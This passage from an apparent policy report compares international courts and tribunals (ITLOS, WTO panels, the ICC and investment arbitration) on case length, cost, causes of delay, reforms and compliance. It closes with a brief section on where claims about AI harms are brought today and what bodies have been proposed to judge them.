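| ITLOS | 37 cases from 1997 to November 2026 | Urgent orders: usually one to two months from request to order. Full cases: median of 2 years 9 months from filing to judgment (eight cases, 1999–2026) | €940,600 for an urgent case; €1,134,900 for *Heroic Idun* (both budgeted) |
| WTO panels | 595 complaints by July 2020, about 640 by the end of 2025 | Average of 17.1 months from the panel's establishment to its published report (1995–July 2020) | No official figure per dispute |
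| International Criminal Court | 11 trials for war crimes or crimes against humanity had reached a verdict by the end of 2025 | Median of 6 years 3 months from surrender to verdict | No official figure per case; about €195 million for the whole court in 2025 |
| Investment arbitration | More than 1,000 ICSID cases by the end of 2024 | Roughly 4 years from registration to award | Average of US$6.4 million for the investor, US$4.7 million for the state and about US$1 million for the tribunal |

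Lawyers and experts account for about nine tenths of the cost of an investment case. The ITLOS figures cover only the tribunal's own spending on a case, so they leave out these costs, and each government pays its own lawyers. In *Heroic Idun*, the tribunal's costs came to less than a tenth of the compensation of about US$12 million plus €2 million, according to ITLOS's *The M/T “Heroic Idun” (No. 2) Case (Marshall Islands/Equatorial Guinea)* (2026). The United Nations runs a fund to help states bring cases to the tribunal, but it held only US$15,464 at the end of 2025, according to ITLOS's *Rapport annuel du Tribunal international du droit de la mer pour 2025* (2026).

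### Weeks for an order, years for a judgment

ITLOS ruled on Argentina's request about the Sea Lion oilfield 46 days after receiving it, and on the two seabed mining companies' requests after 43 days. In 2012 it took 31 days to rule on the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine naval ship that Ghana had detained. Full cases from the same period took much longer, according to the dates in WordDisk's *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*. The boundary case between Bangladesh and Myanmar lasted two years and three months, and the case about the *Virginia G*, a detained tanker, two years and nine months.

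Urgent requests move faster because the judges don't have to decide who is right at this stage. The judges also put other work aside, and the parties file short documents and argue for a few days.

The seabed mining cases, filed in June 2026, are now moving at the slower pace. In August the president of the Seabed Disputes Chamber extended the deadline for the Seabed Authority's defence to 30 March 2027, as ITLOS announced. If the cases take the tribunal's median time, the judgments will come in early 2029. The inquiry the companies are complaining about may be over by then, so the interim orders could matter more than the judgments.

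### Limits that trade panels rarely meet

The WTO's rules set a time for nearly every stage of a dispute. Hoekman and colleagues compared these times with what happened in practice:

| Stage | Start and end | Time in the rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | Request for talks to establishment of a panel | 2 months | 5.4 months |
| Panel | Establishment to published report | 9 months | 17.1 months |
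| Appeal | Notice of appeal to published report | 2–3 months | 4.3 months |
| Compliance panel | Request for the panel to published report | 3 months | 13.2 months |

The two months for consultations are a minimum, since the complaining government can keep talking for as long as it likes. The other three periods are maximums, but a panel that exceeds one only has to write to the members with its reasons and a new estimate of when it will finish.

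The United States pressed for strict deadlines when governments negotiated the WTO's dispute rules, and later attacked the Appellate Body for missing them. But Hoekman and colleagues point out that panels overran their deadlines by about eight months on average, while appeals overran by little more than one month.

A determined government can make a WTO dispute last nearly five years by using every stage, including the time that arbitrators allow it to comply, which averages 11.5 months. The five-year total is only a rough guide because it adds averages from different sets of disputes. WTO rulings generally apply only to future trade, so a government that loses pays nothing for the trade it blocked during the case and has a good reason to delay.

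### Four cases from start to finish

| | *EC–Biotech* | *Heroic Idun* | Lubanga | Perenco v. Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Panel established, 29 August 2003 | Agreement filed, 18 April 2023 | Surrendered to the court, 17 March 2006 | Claim registered, June 2008 |
| Halfway mark | Meeting with scientists, February 2005 | Written arguments complete, March 2025 | Trial opened, 26 January 2009 | Ecuador found liable, September 2014 |
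| Decision | Report published, 29 September 2006 | Judgment, 27 May 2026 | Verdict, 14 March 2012 | Award, 27 September 2019 |
| Last stage | No appeal; members adopted the report in November 2006 | No appeal possible | Appeal judgment, 1 December 2014 | Annulment decision, 28 May 2021 |
| Start to last ruling | 3 years 1 month | 3 years 1 month | 8 years 8 months | About 13 years |

In *EC–Biotech*, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The panel's report came out 37 months after the panel was established, four times the limit. Choosing the three panelists took the first six months. The panel decided in August 2004 to consult scientists and met them the following February. It finished a draft a year later. The final report came out nearly eight months after that, partly because it was more than a thousand pages long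 and had to be published in English, French and Spanish.

*Heroic Idun* took just as long, although the judges formed the chamber in only nine days and the hearing lasted nine. According to ITLOS, the two rounds of written arguments took 23 months. Another six and a half months passed before the hearing opened, and the judgment came seven and a half months after it closed. The Marshall Islands asked for one extension, which pushed back its own deadline by four weeks and Equatorial Guinea's by eight. The case had no major setbacks, so three years seems to be the normal pace when two governments each want two rounds of written arguments.

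The delays in the Lubanga case were mostly about fairness. Nearly three years passed between his surrender and the opening of the trial. In June 2008 the judges halted the case, delaying it by five months, because the prosecutor held documents that might help the defence but had promised the United Nations and others to keep them secret. They halted it again for three months in July 2010, when the prosecutor refused to reveal the identity of an intermediary. The trial took 204 days of hearings, and the appeal took more than two and a half years. The doctors who estimated the witnesses' ages had taken their X-rays before the trial began, so their work delayed the case very little.

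Perenco is an extreme case, but it shows how many things can delay a ruling. In December 2009, the official deciding challenges to the arbitrators upheld one against Charles Brower over his remarks in a magazine interview. The tribunal's president, Lord Bingham, also had to be replaced the next year. The arbitrators ruled on jurisdiction in 2011, liability in 2014 and pollution in principle in 2015, and then waited for their expert. Ecuador's attempt to annul the award added 20 months.

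### What causes the delay

A standing court avoids one of the largest delays, choosing the judges, because they are already in office. ITLOS formed its chamber for the boundary between Ghana and Togo nine days after the two governments asked for it. The WTO has to choose new panelists for each dispute. Citizens of the disputing countries, and of any country that joins as a third party, can't serve unless the parties agree. Parties may reject the names that WTO staff suggest only for compelling reasons, but Hoekman and colleagues found that they routinely reject them anyway. After 20 days either side can ask the director-general to appoint the panel, and the director-general did so in 219 of 313 proceedings. Governments often wait much longer before asking. In the bird flu case against India, choosing the panelists took nearly eight months.

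Frequent turnover may slow panels further. Of the 357 people who had served on panels by 2020, two thirds had done so only once or twice, so many panelists were learning the procedure as they went. At courts with fixed terms, the problem is that a judge's term can end in the middle of a case. Albert Hoffmann, who presided over *Heroic Idun*, stayed on to finish the case even though he was no longer an elected member of the tribunal after September 2023.

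Finding an expert without a conflict of interest also takes time. In Perenco, eleven months passed between the arbitrators' interim decision and the expert's appointment, partly because the arbitrators first urged the parties to settle. The International Criminal Court was much faster with Duterte's medical panel, appointing it about five weeks after his lawyers asked for an adjournment. The judges chose the panel from the Registrar's shortlist without waiting for the two sides to agree.

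Cases also take longer when there are many documents to read. The parties in *EC–Biotech* filed some 20,000 pages of supporting material. Translation adds to the work. At the criminal court, the accused has a right to witness statements in a language he fully understands. ITLOS hires interpreters and translators for each case, and in 2025 temporary staff of this kind accounted for 58 per cent of its spending on cases, according to its *Report on budgetary matters for the financial period 2025* (2026). It spent €9,208 on translating the arguments in the *Zheng He* case, which then settled.

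Preliminary objections, in which a party argues that the court has no power to hear the case, can suspend the rest of the proceedings. The Maldives raised such objections against Mauritius in December 2019, and the judges took 13 months to rule on them, nearly a third of the whole case. In *Heroic Idun*, Equatorial Guinea also disputed the chamber's powers, but the judges dealt with its objections in the final judgment. Waiting until then saves time if the objections fail, but if they succeed, both sides have paid for an unnecessary full hearing. The arbitrator Lucy Greenwood compared ICSID cases and found in 2011 that those with a separate first stage for objections took longer on average.

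Sometimes the parties want more time. Mexico's written defence in the *Zheng He* case was due in August 2025. The tribunal's president postponed it four times, always with Luxembourg's agreement, until it was due on 16 March 2026. On that day the president removed the case from the list because the two governments had settled. They were probably using those seven months to negotiate, so the delay should not be counted as a failure of the court.

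### How much of the delay is technical?

No study appears to have measured how much of the delay comes from technical evidence. Marceau and Hawkins noted that consulting scientists has sometimes doubled the length of a trade case, but they did not separate the experts' effect from the other things that make such cases hard.

The dates give a rough estimate of how much of each case was spent on technical questions. In *EC–Biotech*, about six of the 37 months passed between the decision to consult scientists and the meeting with them. In *Perenco*, the expert took 29 of about 156 months, and the whole period between the interim decision on pollution and the award was nearly a third of the case. The dispute over Duterte's health delayed the hearing on the charges from September 2025 to February 2026. In *Heroic Idun*, technical questions took almost no time.

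These estimates leave out the time judges spend understanding the evidence, because it doesn't appear in case calendars. The *EC–Biotech* panel took a year to write its draft after meeting the scientists, and would surely have needed less for a tariff case. Comparing whole cases gives a higher estimate. Seven panels that consulted scientists on food, animal or plant health and reported between 2008 and 2022 took 25 to 40 months from establishment to published report, compared with an average of 17.1 months for all panels. Some of that gap has other causes. Health disputes are politically sensitive and produce long submissions, and the pandemic delayed the avocado case by about six months. The true share probably lies between the two estimates, which are far apart.

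### Too much work, or too little

Staff shortages have at times delayed WTO panels. In 2014 Roberto Azevêdo, then the director-general, told members that disputes were running late because the organization had too few experienced lawyers, and he promised to move posts. Governments were bringing fewer disputes by then, about 17 a year from 2010 to 2014 compared with about 41 a year from 1995 to 1999, according to Hoekman and colleagues. But each case took more work, and fewer ended early. Governments used to settle almost two thirds of disputes during consultations, and that share has since fallen to about half.

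Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, counted 327 disputes against the United States, the European Union, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025, about half of all WTO disputes. Comerma also cites research showing that earlier rulings make early settlement more likely, because both sides can better predict the result. If so, the loss of the Appellate Body may slow even disputes that nobody would have appealed.

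ITLOS, by contrast, has few cases for its size. It has 21 judges and 39 staff, and has received 37 cases in thirty years. In 2025 it spent €11.8 million, including €497,050 (about 4 per cent) on cases. At 2025 prices, its running costs come to roughly €9 million for each case it has received, about eight times what it budgeted for *Heroic Idun*.

Governments often go elsewhere, partly because arbitration is the default when two states have not chosen the same procedure. By June 2026, they had taken 15 disputes to arbitration under Annex VII of the convention, 14 of them administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *PCA Publishes Contribution to 2026 Report of United Nations Secretary-General*, 2026). The court handled 251 cases of all kinds in 2025, including commercial ones (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026).

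Full ITLOS cases still take about three years even when there is no queue. A light caseload also doesn't mean the tribunal is ready for a sudden rush. Its budget for 2025 and 2026 allowed for two urgent cases, but three arrived between June and October 2026. States asked it to keep its other spending flat, and it drew up its proposals for 2027 and 2028 in March 2026, before the seabed mining and Ghana–Togo cases arrived. The proposals include money for two more urgent cases but none for the three that arrived in 2026. States have found extra money before, including €1.2 million for the advisory opinion on climate change.

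At the criminal court, the size of each case causes more delay than the number of cases. A trial with more than 200 days of hearings occupies three judges for years, and the court has only eighteen, some of whom must be free to hear appeals.

### What has made cases faster

The clearest improvement is in trade appeals. Since 2020, a group of WTO members that includes the European Union and China has used arbitrators in place of the Appellate Body, with a limit of 90 days. The arbitrators took 76 days in a 2022 dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries and 90 days in a 2025 dispute over Chinese court orders on patents, compared with an average of about 130 days at the Appellate Body. Arbitrators can ask the parties to drop weaker points and keep their submissions short, which may be why they meet the limit. However, they have decided very few appeals, and the United States does not take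 part.

In 2019 the criminal court's judges gave themselves ten months to deliver a verdict after closing statements. Before that, they took about 21 months in the case against Germain Katanga and 16 in the one against Jean-Pierre Bemba, though they took less than seven in the Lubanga case. In the two trials that ended in 2025, the verdicts took seven and a half months and just under ten. But the verdict in the case against Al Hassan, a member of the armed group that held Timbuktu, took 13 months in 2023 and 2024. The rule seems to have ended the worst delays, though it affects only the last stage of trials that take years to reach it.

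ICSID's 2022 rules give arbitrators 240 days after the last submissions to deliver an award. The old limit was 120 days, but the arbitrators could decide when it started. The new rules also offer an expedited procedure that would take a little over a year from the first session to the award. Both sides must agree to it, and a state facing a large claim has little reason to want a faster award. Most cases under the new rules have not yet reached an award, so it is not yet known how much time they save.

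ITLOS updated its guidelines on preparing and presenting cases in September 2025, but has published no estimate of the effect. A bigger change could be to require most evidence in the first filings, as the Unified Patent Court does, and to hold only one round of written pleadings. The parties in *Heroic Idun* had two rounds, with four to seven months for each document. A single round would have saved about eight months, more than any reform in the four forums has saved so far. Governments would have to accept less time to prepare, and at ITLOS they have usually asked for more.

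## Are the decisions obeyed?

Governments that lose an international case usually act on the ruling, but often later than the court ordered and without doing everything it required. Open refusal is less common, though it followed some of the best-known rulings of the past thirty years. The trade and criminal courts now also face a government that is working against the courts themselves.

### What the winner can do

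At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the losing government gets a reasonable period to change its measure. If it doesn't, the two sides try to agree on compensation, normally lower tariffs on other goods. If that fails, the winner can ask the members for permission to suspend trade concessions, and only a consensus against the request can stop it. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators estimate how much trade the winner loses each year because of the measure. The winner can block up to that much trade, so retaliation is not a fine, and it does not compensate for trade already lost.

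Retaliation works better for countries with large markets. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua and Barbuda suspend US$21 million a year of American intellectual property rights, because the United States had shut out its online casinos. Years later Antigua still had not done so. After arbitrators allowed Brazil in 2009 to retaliate over American cotton subsidies, partly against patents and copyrights, the United States agreed to pay US$147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers.

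An investor who wins an award against a state at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) can seek to collect it in more than 150 countries, because article 54 of the ICSID Convention requires every member state to enforce the sum awarded. But article 55 leaves each country's rules on state immunity in place. These generally protect embassies, warships and central bank reserves, so the investor has to find commercial property belonging to the losing state. Sometimes the investor's home government also puts pressure on that state. In 2012 the United States withdrew trade preferences from Argentina over two unpaid awards, and the next year Argentina settled five awards at a discount of about a quarter, paying in bonds.

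The International Criminal Court depends on its member states to arrest suspects. If a state refuses, the judges can find that it has not complied and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the members' governing body, which has no power to punish anyone. Compliance is mostly no longer a problem after an arrest, because a convicted person is already in custody.

The law of the sea tribunal has the weakest means of enforcement. National courts don't have to enforce its decisions, except those of its Seabed Disputes Chamber, and the law of the sea convention has no equivalent of the UN Charter rule that lets the winner of a World Court case go to the Security Council. Compliance therefore depends on reputation and reciprocity, since a state that holds a foreign ship may later need one of its own released. These pressures can be enough, as when Ghana released the Argentine naval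 ship *Libertad* four days after the tribunal's order in December 2012.

### How often do losers comply?

The best-known compliance figures are for the WTO. William Davey, a former director of its legal affairs division, put the rate of successful implementation in the first decade at about 83 per cent. In 2007 Bruce Wilson, a later director, reported that nearly every losing government had promised to comply and that most had already done so. These counts depend on whether the loser changed its rules and whether the winner kept complaining. Stephen Chaudoin, Jeffrey Kucik and Krzysztof Pelc looked at trade instead, and in 2016 they reported little sign that imports of the disputed products rose after a case. Both findings can be true, because a government can rewrite a rule without letting in more goods, and the winner may drop the matter because it has lost patience.

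No compliance rate appears to exist for the law of the sea tribunal. The closest comparison is the World Court, where the lawyer Matei Alexianu judged in 2023 that states had complied with about half of the court's provisional measures.

Arrests are the natural measure of whether the criminal court is obeyed. By late 2025 it had issued about 60 public warrants, and just over 20 had led to a suspect being taken into its custody. Tomoko Akane, the court's president, said in *Presentation of the Court’s Annual Report to the United Nations* (2026) that 32 publicly known warrants remained unexecuted at the end of its latest reporting year. Some suspects died before being arrested, and these figures exclude sealed warrants.

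ICSID publishes no record of which awards states have paid. Emmanuel Gaillard and Ilija Mitrev Penusliski compiled one from public information in 2020 and concluded that most states eventually pay or settle, and that a small group of states accounts for most of the refusals. Settlements are often confidential, so it is hard to tell how much less than the full award investors accept.

| Forum | What backs a ruling | Measured compliance | Weakness of the measure |
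|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Trade retaliation, up to the value of the trade lost | About 83% of adverse rulings in the first decade | Changed rules may not change trade, and blocked rulings don't count |
| Investment arbitration | National courts, against commercial property | Most states pay or settle; no reliable percentage | Relies on public information, and settlements hide discounts |
| International Criminal Court | Arrest by member states | A little over a third of public warrants led to custody | Leaves out sealed warrants |
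| Law of the sea tribunal | Reputation and reciprocity | No overall rate | Only individual cases |

### The beef that stayed out

The dispute over hormones in beef shows why a single compliance rate can mislead. WTO members adopted the ruling against the European ban in February 1998, and Europe had until 13 May 1999 to comply, but it kept the ban and said it needed more research. The United States asked to block US$202 million of European trade a year. Arbitrators estimated how much more beef Americans and Canadians would have sold without the ban, and allowed the United States to block US$116.8 million a year and Canada C$11.3 million.

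In July 1999 the United States put duties of 100 per cent on a list of European foods that included Roquefort cheese, foie gras and truffles. It targeted producers who had nothing to do with hormones in beef so that they would complain to their own governments. They did, but Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. In 2003 it replaced the ban with a new version, which led to the *Continued Suspension* case. The 2008 appeal ruling in that case left both the ban and the duties in place.

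Officials then negotiated a compromise. In 2009 Europe agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef from untreated cattle duty-free, and later raised the quota to 45,000 tonnes. The United States lifted its last duties in 2011, and Canada reached a similar agreement that year. A further deal in 2019 reserved 35,000 tonnes of the quota for American exporters. The ban on hormone-treated beef is still in force, 28 years after the ruling against it.

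This outcome completely failed to comply with the ruling, but it ended the dispute. American ranchers who raise untreated cattle probably gained more from it than they would have from the ruling alone, and European consumers kept the rule their governments wanted. Cheese and truffle producers bore the cost of the dispute for twelve years.

### How the trade system lost its appeal judges

Every WTO government must consent to a new appointment to the Appellate Body. In 2016 the United States opposed a second term for the South Korean judge Seung Wha Chang, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five American complaints: that the judges missed the 90-day deadline, stayed on cases after their terms ended, gave opinions on issues the dispute did not raise, reviewed the meaning of national law, and treated their own reports as precedent.

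An appeal at the World Trade Organization needs three judges. Two judges' terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving only one, whose term ended in November 2020. On 18 December 2019, in a dispute with India over steel duties, the United States became the first country to file an appeal when there were too few judges to hear it.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*, the WTO had counted 32 appeals into the void by April 2025, 11 of them in complaints against the United States. The European Union filed another in November 2025 and the United States filed one in February 2026, bringing the total to at least 34. Nobody seems to have published a full count for late 2026.

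The American appeal concerned clean energy tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered a bonus for using American-made parts. China complained to the WTO, and on 30 January 2026 a panel ruled that the bonuses broke the WTO agreements on trade in goods, investment measures and subsidies (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States appealed on 24 February, at the same meeting at which it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The American envoy said the panel had missed a chance to deal with China's non-market policies.

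Naidu argues that the governments that most want new rules on other countries' subsidies have shown that they can keep prohibited subsidies of their own without real consequences. This is right as a matter of law, since China cannot get permission to retaliate while the appeal is pending. The ruling's practical effect is less clear, because Congress had voted in 2025 to phase out many of the underlying credits for domestic reasons. A study that only checked whether the measure still existed might one day count this case as compliance.

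The EU has also appealed into the void. In the dispute over Indonesian steel, the EU (2026) told other members that the panel had made serious legal errors and that the EU would give its full arguments once an appeal body was available. It added that Indonesia had refused several offers of arbitration and had itself blocked an earlier ruling, on raw materials, by appealing into the void. Since 2021, European law has let the EU retaliate against a government that blocks a ruling this way and won't accept arbitration. When a smaller country with a small market and no such law wins a ruling, the loser's appeal into the void usually ends the dispute.

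### The interim arrangement

The governments that have used arbitrators for appeals since 2020 belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They have promised that, in disputes with each other, they will not block rulings by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. According to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026), Cambodia's entry in September brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members (counting each EU state separately) with 60.4 per cent of world trade. Participants include China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil.

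Arbitrators drawn at random from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. The arrangement's two best-known awards concern Chinese patent orders and Colombia's duties on frozen fries. Turkey had not joined, but it made a similar one-off agreement with the EU for a dispute over medicines and lost that appeal in July 2022 (Pahis 2024, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*).

In six years the arrangement has produced only two awards and a borrowed procedure, but it also keeps its members from appealing into the void. Before the Appellate Body collapsed, governments had appealed about 90 per cent of the last 105 panel reports, according to a figure that Pahis cites. Costa Rica, which had joined the arrangement, accepted its 2022 loss over Mexican avocados without appealing. That one decision doesn't prove why Costa Rica accepted the loss, but a government that knows it will get a real ruling in 90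 days has less reason to appeal just for delay.

Even a final ruling does not guarantee that a state will obey it. In February 2026, more than three years after the award on frozen fries, the EU welcomed Colombia's efforts to comply but said the matter was not resolved.

### A ship and a sea

In September 2013 Russian forces boarded the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship flying the Dutch flag, after activists tried to climb an oil platform in the Pechora Sea. They detained all 30 people on board. On 22 November the law of the sea tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the people once the Netherlands posted a bond of €3.6 million. Russia had refused to take part in the case and said it would not be bound by the result.

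Yet the detainees were out of prison within days, on bail from Russian courts, and a general amnesty in December let them go home. The ship left in August 2014. Russia never described any of this as complying with the order. In 2017 arbitrators set damages at about €5.4 million, and in 2019 Russia, which had denied their authority for six years, paid €2.7 million in a settlement with the Netherlands. Something similar happened after the tribunal ordered Russia in May 2019 to free three Ukrainian naval vessels and their 24 crew. The sailors went home in a prisoner exchange that September and the ships followed in November, both after the deadline.

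China has given up much less since it lost to the Philippines in July 2016. It called the award null and void. In 2019 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research project in Washington, divided the award into 11 parts that it could check and found China in compliance with two. On another, China's position was too vague to judge. Filipino fishermen regained access to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, after President Rodrigo Duterte set the award aside in exchange for better relations. But by 2019 Chinese boats were again digging up giant clams on the reefs. Chinese ships have since used water cannon to drive Philippine vessels from the shoal.

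The two outcomes probably differed less because of the judges than because of what they asked for. Russia could release thirty people and an old ship and lose almost nothing, provided it could call the decision its own. China would have had to give up Mischief Reef, where it had built a military airfield.

### Spain's unpaid awards

Spain offered generous payments for solar and wind power in the 2000s and cut them after the financial crisis. Investors brought about 50 cases under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. By 2025 Spain had lost more than 25 of them and owed well over €1.5 billion before interest.

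Spain's main argument is that EU law forbids it to pay. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that investors from one EU country cannot use the Energy Charter Treaty to arbitrate against another EU country. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that one award, of €101 million to the investor Antin, was unlawful state aid, and told Spain not to pay it. If Spain did pay, it would have to try to get the money back.

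That rule does not bind courts outside the EU. The High Court of Australia held in 2023 that Spain had waived its immunity from recognition of an award, but not from seizure of its property. In 2024, an English appeal court rejected Spain's immunity defence to registering awards, and an American appeal court let similar claims go ahead. Creditors have pursued Spanish assets abroad, including a Spanish school building in London. Some investors have sold their awards to funds that specialize in collecting them.

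Under article 54, investors with a single judgment have had to search for Spanish property in several countries. Refusing to pay is expensive for Spain too, since interest accumulates and every court case costs money. But Spain has two conflicting legal duties, and the institution that enforces the European one is much closer.

### A criminal court under attack

In its latest reporting year, the International Criminal Court referred two findings of non-compliance to the Assembly of States Parties. One, in March 2026, concerned a member state that had received Vladimir Putin without arresting him, as Mongolia had done in September 2024. Neither country was likely to arrest the president of Russia, and other governments had earlier hosted Omar al-Bashir of Sudan without arresting him. In a 2026 decision covered by EJIL: Talk!, the judges also recognized that a state may face conflicting legal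 duties if a suspect comes to peace talks convened by the United Nations.

The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court and rejects its claim to jurisdiction over Americans or Israelis without their governments' consent. Marc Weller, in a post summarized in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two Weeks in Review* (2026), defends that jurisdiction, arguing that because a state can try foreigners for crimes on its territory, it can delegate that power to a court. The argument is strong, but it has not persuaded the US government, which first sanctioned the prosecutor's office in 2020 and lifted those sanctions in 2021.

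The present sanctions rest on an executive order of 6 February 2025, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (The White House, 2025). By August 2026 they covered nine of the eighteen judges, including Akane, and on 9 October the United States extended them to the court itself. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that the measures cut the court off from US dollars, American financial services and technology companies, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. The court keeps phone records, satellite images and hours of video, so losing technology suppliers could harm it as much as losing a bank.

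Eight American allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, objected to the US sanctions in a joint statement. The EU could use its blocking statute to forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions, but it had not yet done so when they began. Three judges are suing the US government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The member states moved this year's Assembly from New York to The Hague because sanctioned officials and some delegates might have been unable to attend, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). Russia has also acted against the court's officials. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine ICC elected officials in their absence to between three and a half and fifteen years in prison.

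Meanwhile, the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, had been on leave since May 2025 during an investigation into allegations of sexual assault, which Khan denied. On 24 July 2026 the member states removed Khan for serious misconduct and serious breach of duty, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Removed* (2026). Of the 125 member states, 82 voted for removal, as CNA's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026) reports, well over the absolute majority that the Rome Statute requires. On EJIL: Talk!, Yuval Shany and Maria Varaki defend the states for weighing the damage to the court's credibility, but acknowledge the controversy over the procedure.

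Six states gave notice of withdrawal in the reporting year, though Hungary took its notice back. Arrests have continued, but they tend to happen when a government wants to carry out the warrant. Germany handed over the Libyan suspect Khaled El Hishri in December 2025. The Philippines had surrendered Duterte nine months earlier, despite having left the court in 2019. His successor was by then a political enemy of the Duterte family.

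### Power, or doubts about the ruling?

A government's power affects how much it loses by refusing a ruling, but it is a poor guide to which rulings the government will refuse. Many of the refusals above could be explained by power, but powerful states also obey. The United States lifted its steel tariffs in December 2003, weeks after it lost at the WTO and with European retaliation about to begin. China dropped its export quotas on rare earths soon after losing a case in 2014. Governments of modest means also refuse, as Panama did when it appealed into the void in a dispute over Costa Rican food. About two thirds of the appeals into the void counted by April 2025 came from disputes in which the United States was not the defendant.

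Losing governments more often say that the ruling was bad. China attacked the choice of arbitrators, four of whom were appointed by the Japanese president of the law of the sea tribunal. Spain had a real grievance in one case. In 2020 an ICSID committee annulled a €128 million award to the investor Eiser because an arbitrator had not disclosed long-standing ties to the firm that supplied Eiser's damages expert. But Spain has not started paying the awards that annulment committees upheld, which suggests that doubts about quality are not driving its behaviour.

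The interim arrangement addresses several of the American complaints about the Appellate Body, which allows a similar test. Its arbitrators have met the 90-day limit, and Pahis notes that their reading of the anti-dumping rules in the frozen fries award matched arguments the United States had been making for years. The United States still hasn't joined. Its objections may go deeper than the five on METI's list, or a government that expects to lose cases may prefer to have no judge. Better reasoning wouldn't have made much difference under either explanation.

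The number of people at home who can block the change is a better predictor than either. Lauren Peritz, who studied compliance with WTO rulings, found that countries comply less when more political actors have a veto. The EU's palm oil dispute with Indonesia and Malaysia fits this pattern closely. Panels had told the EU to review the data it used to decide which biofuels drive deforestation. The European Commission did so and amended its rules in April 2026, but the European Parliament objected in July, and the EU told WTO members that month that the amendments would not take effect as planned. Indonesia has asked for permission to retaliate, and the EU has formally objected. The United States has not carried out a 2000 ruling on music royalties in bars and restaurants for much the same reason, since only Congress can change the law.

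### Do technical cases fare worse?

No study appears to have compared compliance in technical and non-technical cases, so the answer has to come from individual disputes. Those over hormones and genetically modified crops suggest that compliance in technical cases is poor. The EU still reports every month to WTO members on a biotech ruling they adopted in 2006. In July 2026 it listed the latest crops it had authorized, after votes in which its member states again failed to reach a majority for or against. But the same agenda includes an older dispute over music royalties, which did not require scientific experts.

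Most governments that lost over food, animal or plant health changed their rules. Australia let in New Zealand apples in 2011, for the first time in ninety years. Japan gave up its fire blight restrictions on American apples in 2005, after a second panel ruled against it, and India settled the bird flu dispute in 2023 by cutting tariffs on some American farm products. States have a fairly good record of obeying the World Court in technical cases too. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica for the damaged wetland within weeks of the 2018 judgment, and Uganda began paying Congo in annual instalments of US$65 million in 2022. Ecuador lost its main cases to Burlington and Perenco, then settled with both companies and paid.

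Technical rulings do give losing governments one extra way to delay, because a government can commission a new study and say that it has now complied. Checking that claim may take another panel and more experts. Japan did something similar after the whaling judgment. It cancelled its Antarctic hunt for the 2014–15 season, redesigned the research programme, and went back in late 2015 with a smaller quota. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic for good only in 2019, when it left the whaling commission and began commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment had condemned the design of one programme, so arguably it required only a new design.

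### What courts change without being obeyed

Compliance rates leave out every dispute that ended before a ruling. José Alvarez points out in *Mythic Courts* (2020) that even the threat of a case can change how a state behaves. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found in 2000 that defendants in trade disputes made their largest concessions before a panel ruled, when giving way still looked voluntary. Malaysia and Singapore settled their dispute over land reclamation before the arbitrators had to decide it.

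Courts can also influence what governments and national courts do beyond the cases they decide. Alvarez thinks the Rome Statute's greatest achievement may be its agreed definitions of international crimes, which national courts can apply. A 2017 study by Geoff Dancy and Florencia Montal, which Alvarez cites, suggests that the International Criminal Court's investigations may lead to more domestic human rights prosecutions. Although China ignores the South China Sea award, more than twenty governments have called on it to comply, and Indonesia has cited the award against Chinese claims in its own waters. It is hard to know how much of this the courts caused. A government may prosecute its own officials for reasons unrelated to the court, and Alvarez warns that courts lose legitimacy when their founders promise effects that the courts cannot produce.

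Settlement also depends on what will happen if the talks fail. A government that can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body has less reason to offer anything, and a complainant who knows this may accept poor terms. WTO members still use the system. They filed 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). That is still far fewer than in the late 1990s.

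## What bodies have been proposed to judge AI harms?

No international court specializes in AI harm, and no government appears to have formally proposed one. Proposals come mostly from academics and research institutes, and most give only a few lines to who would decide a dispute. Some would create a court for states, some would create a body that hears claims from injured people, and some would let a technical body decide whether a government has broken limits on AI development.

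### Where complaints go today

A person harmed by an AI system normally has to sue in a national court. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* explains that tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, lets victims claim damages and sometimes get a court order to stop the conduct. One of its examples is a US school system that fired large numbers of teachers based on ratings from an algorithm that gave inconsistent results when fed the same data twice.

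Claims in national courts have become very broad. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. In November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, so a court would be applying one state's consumer law to a question that affects people everywhere.

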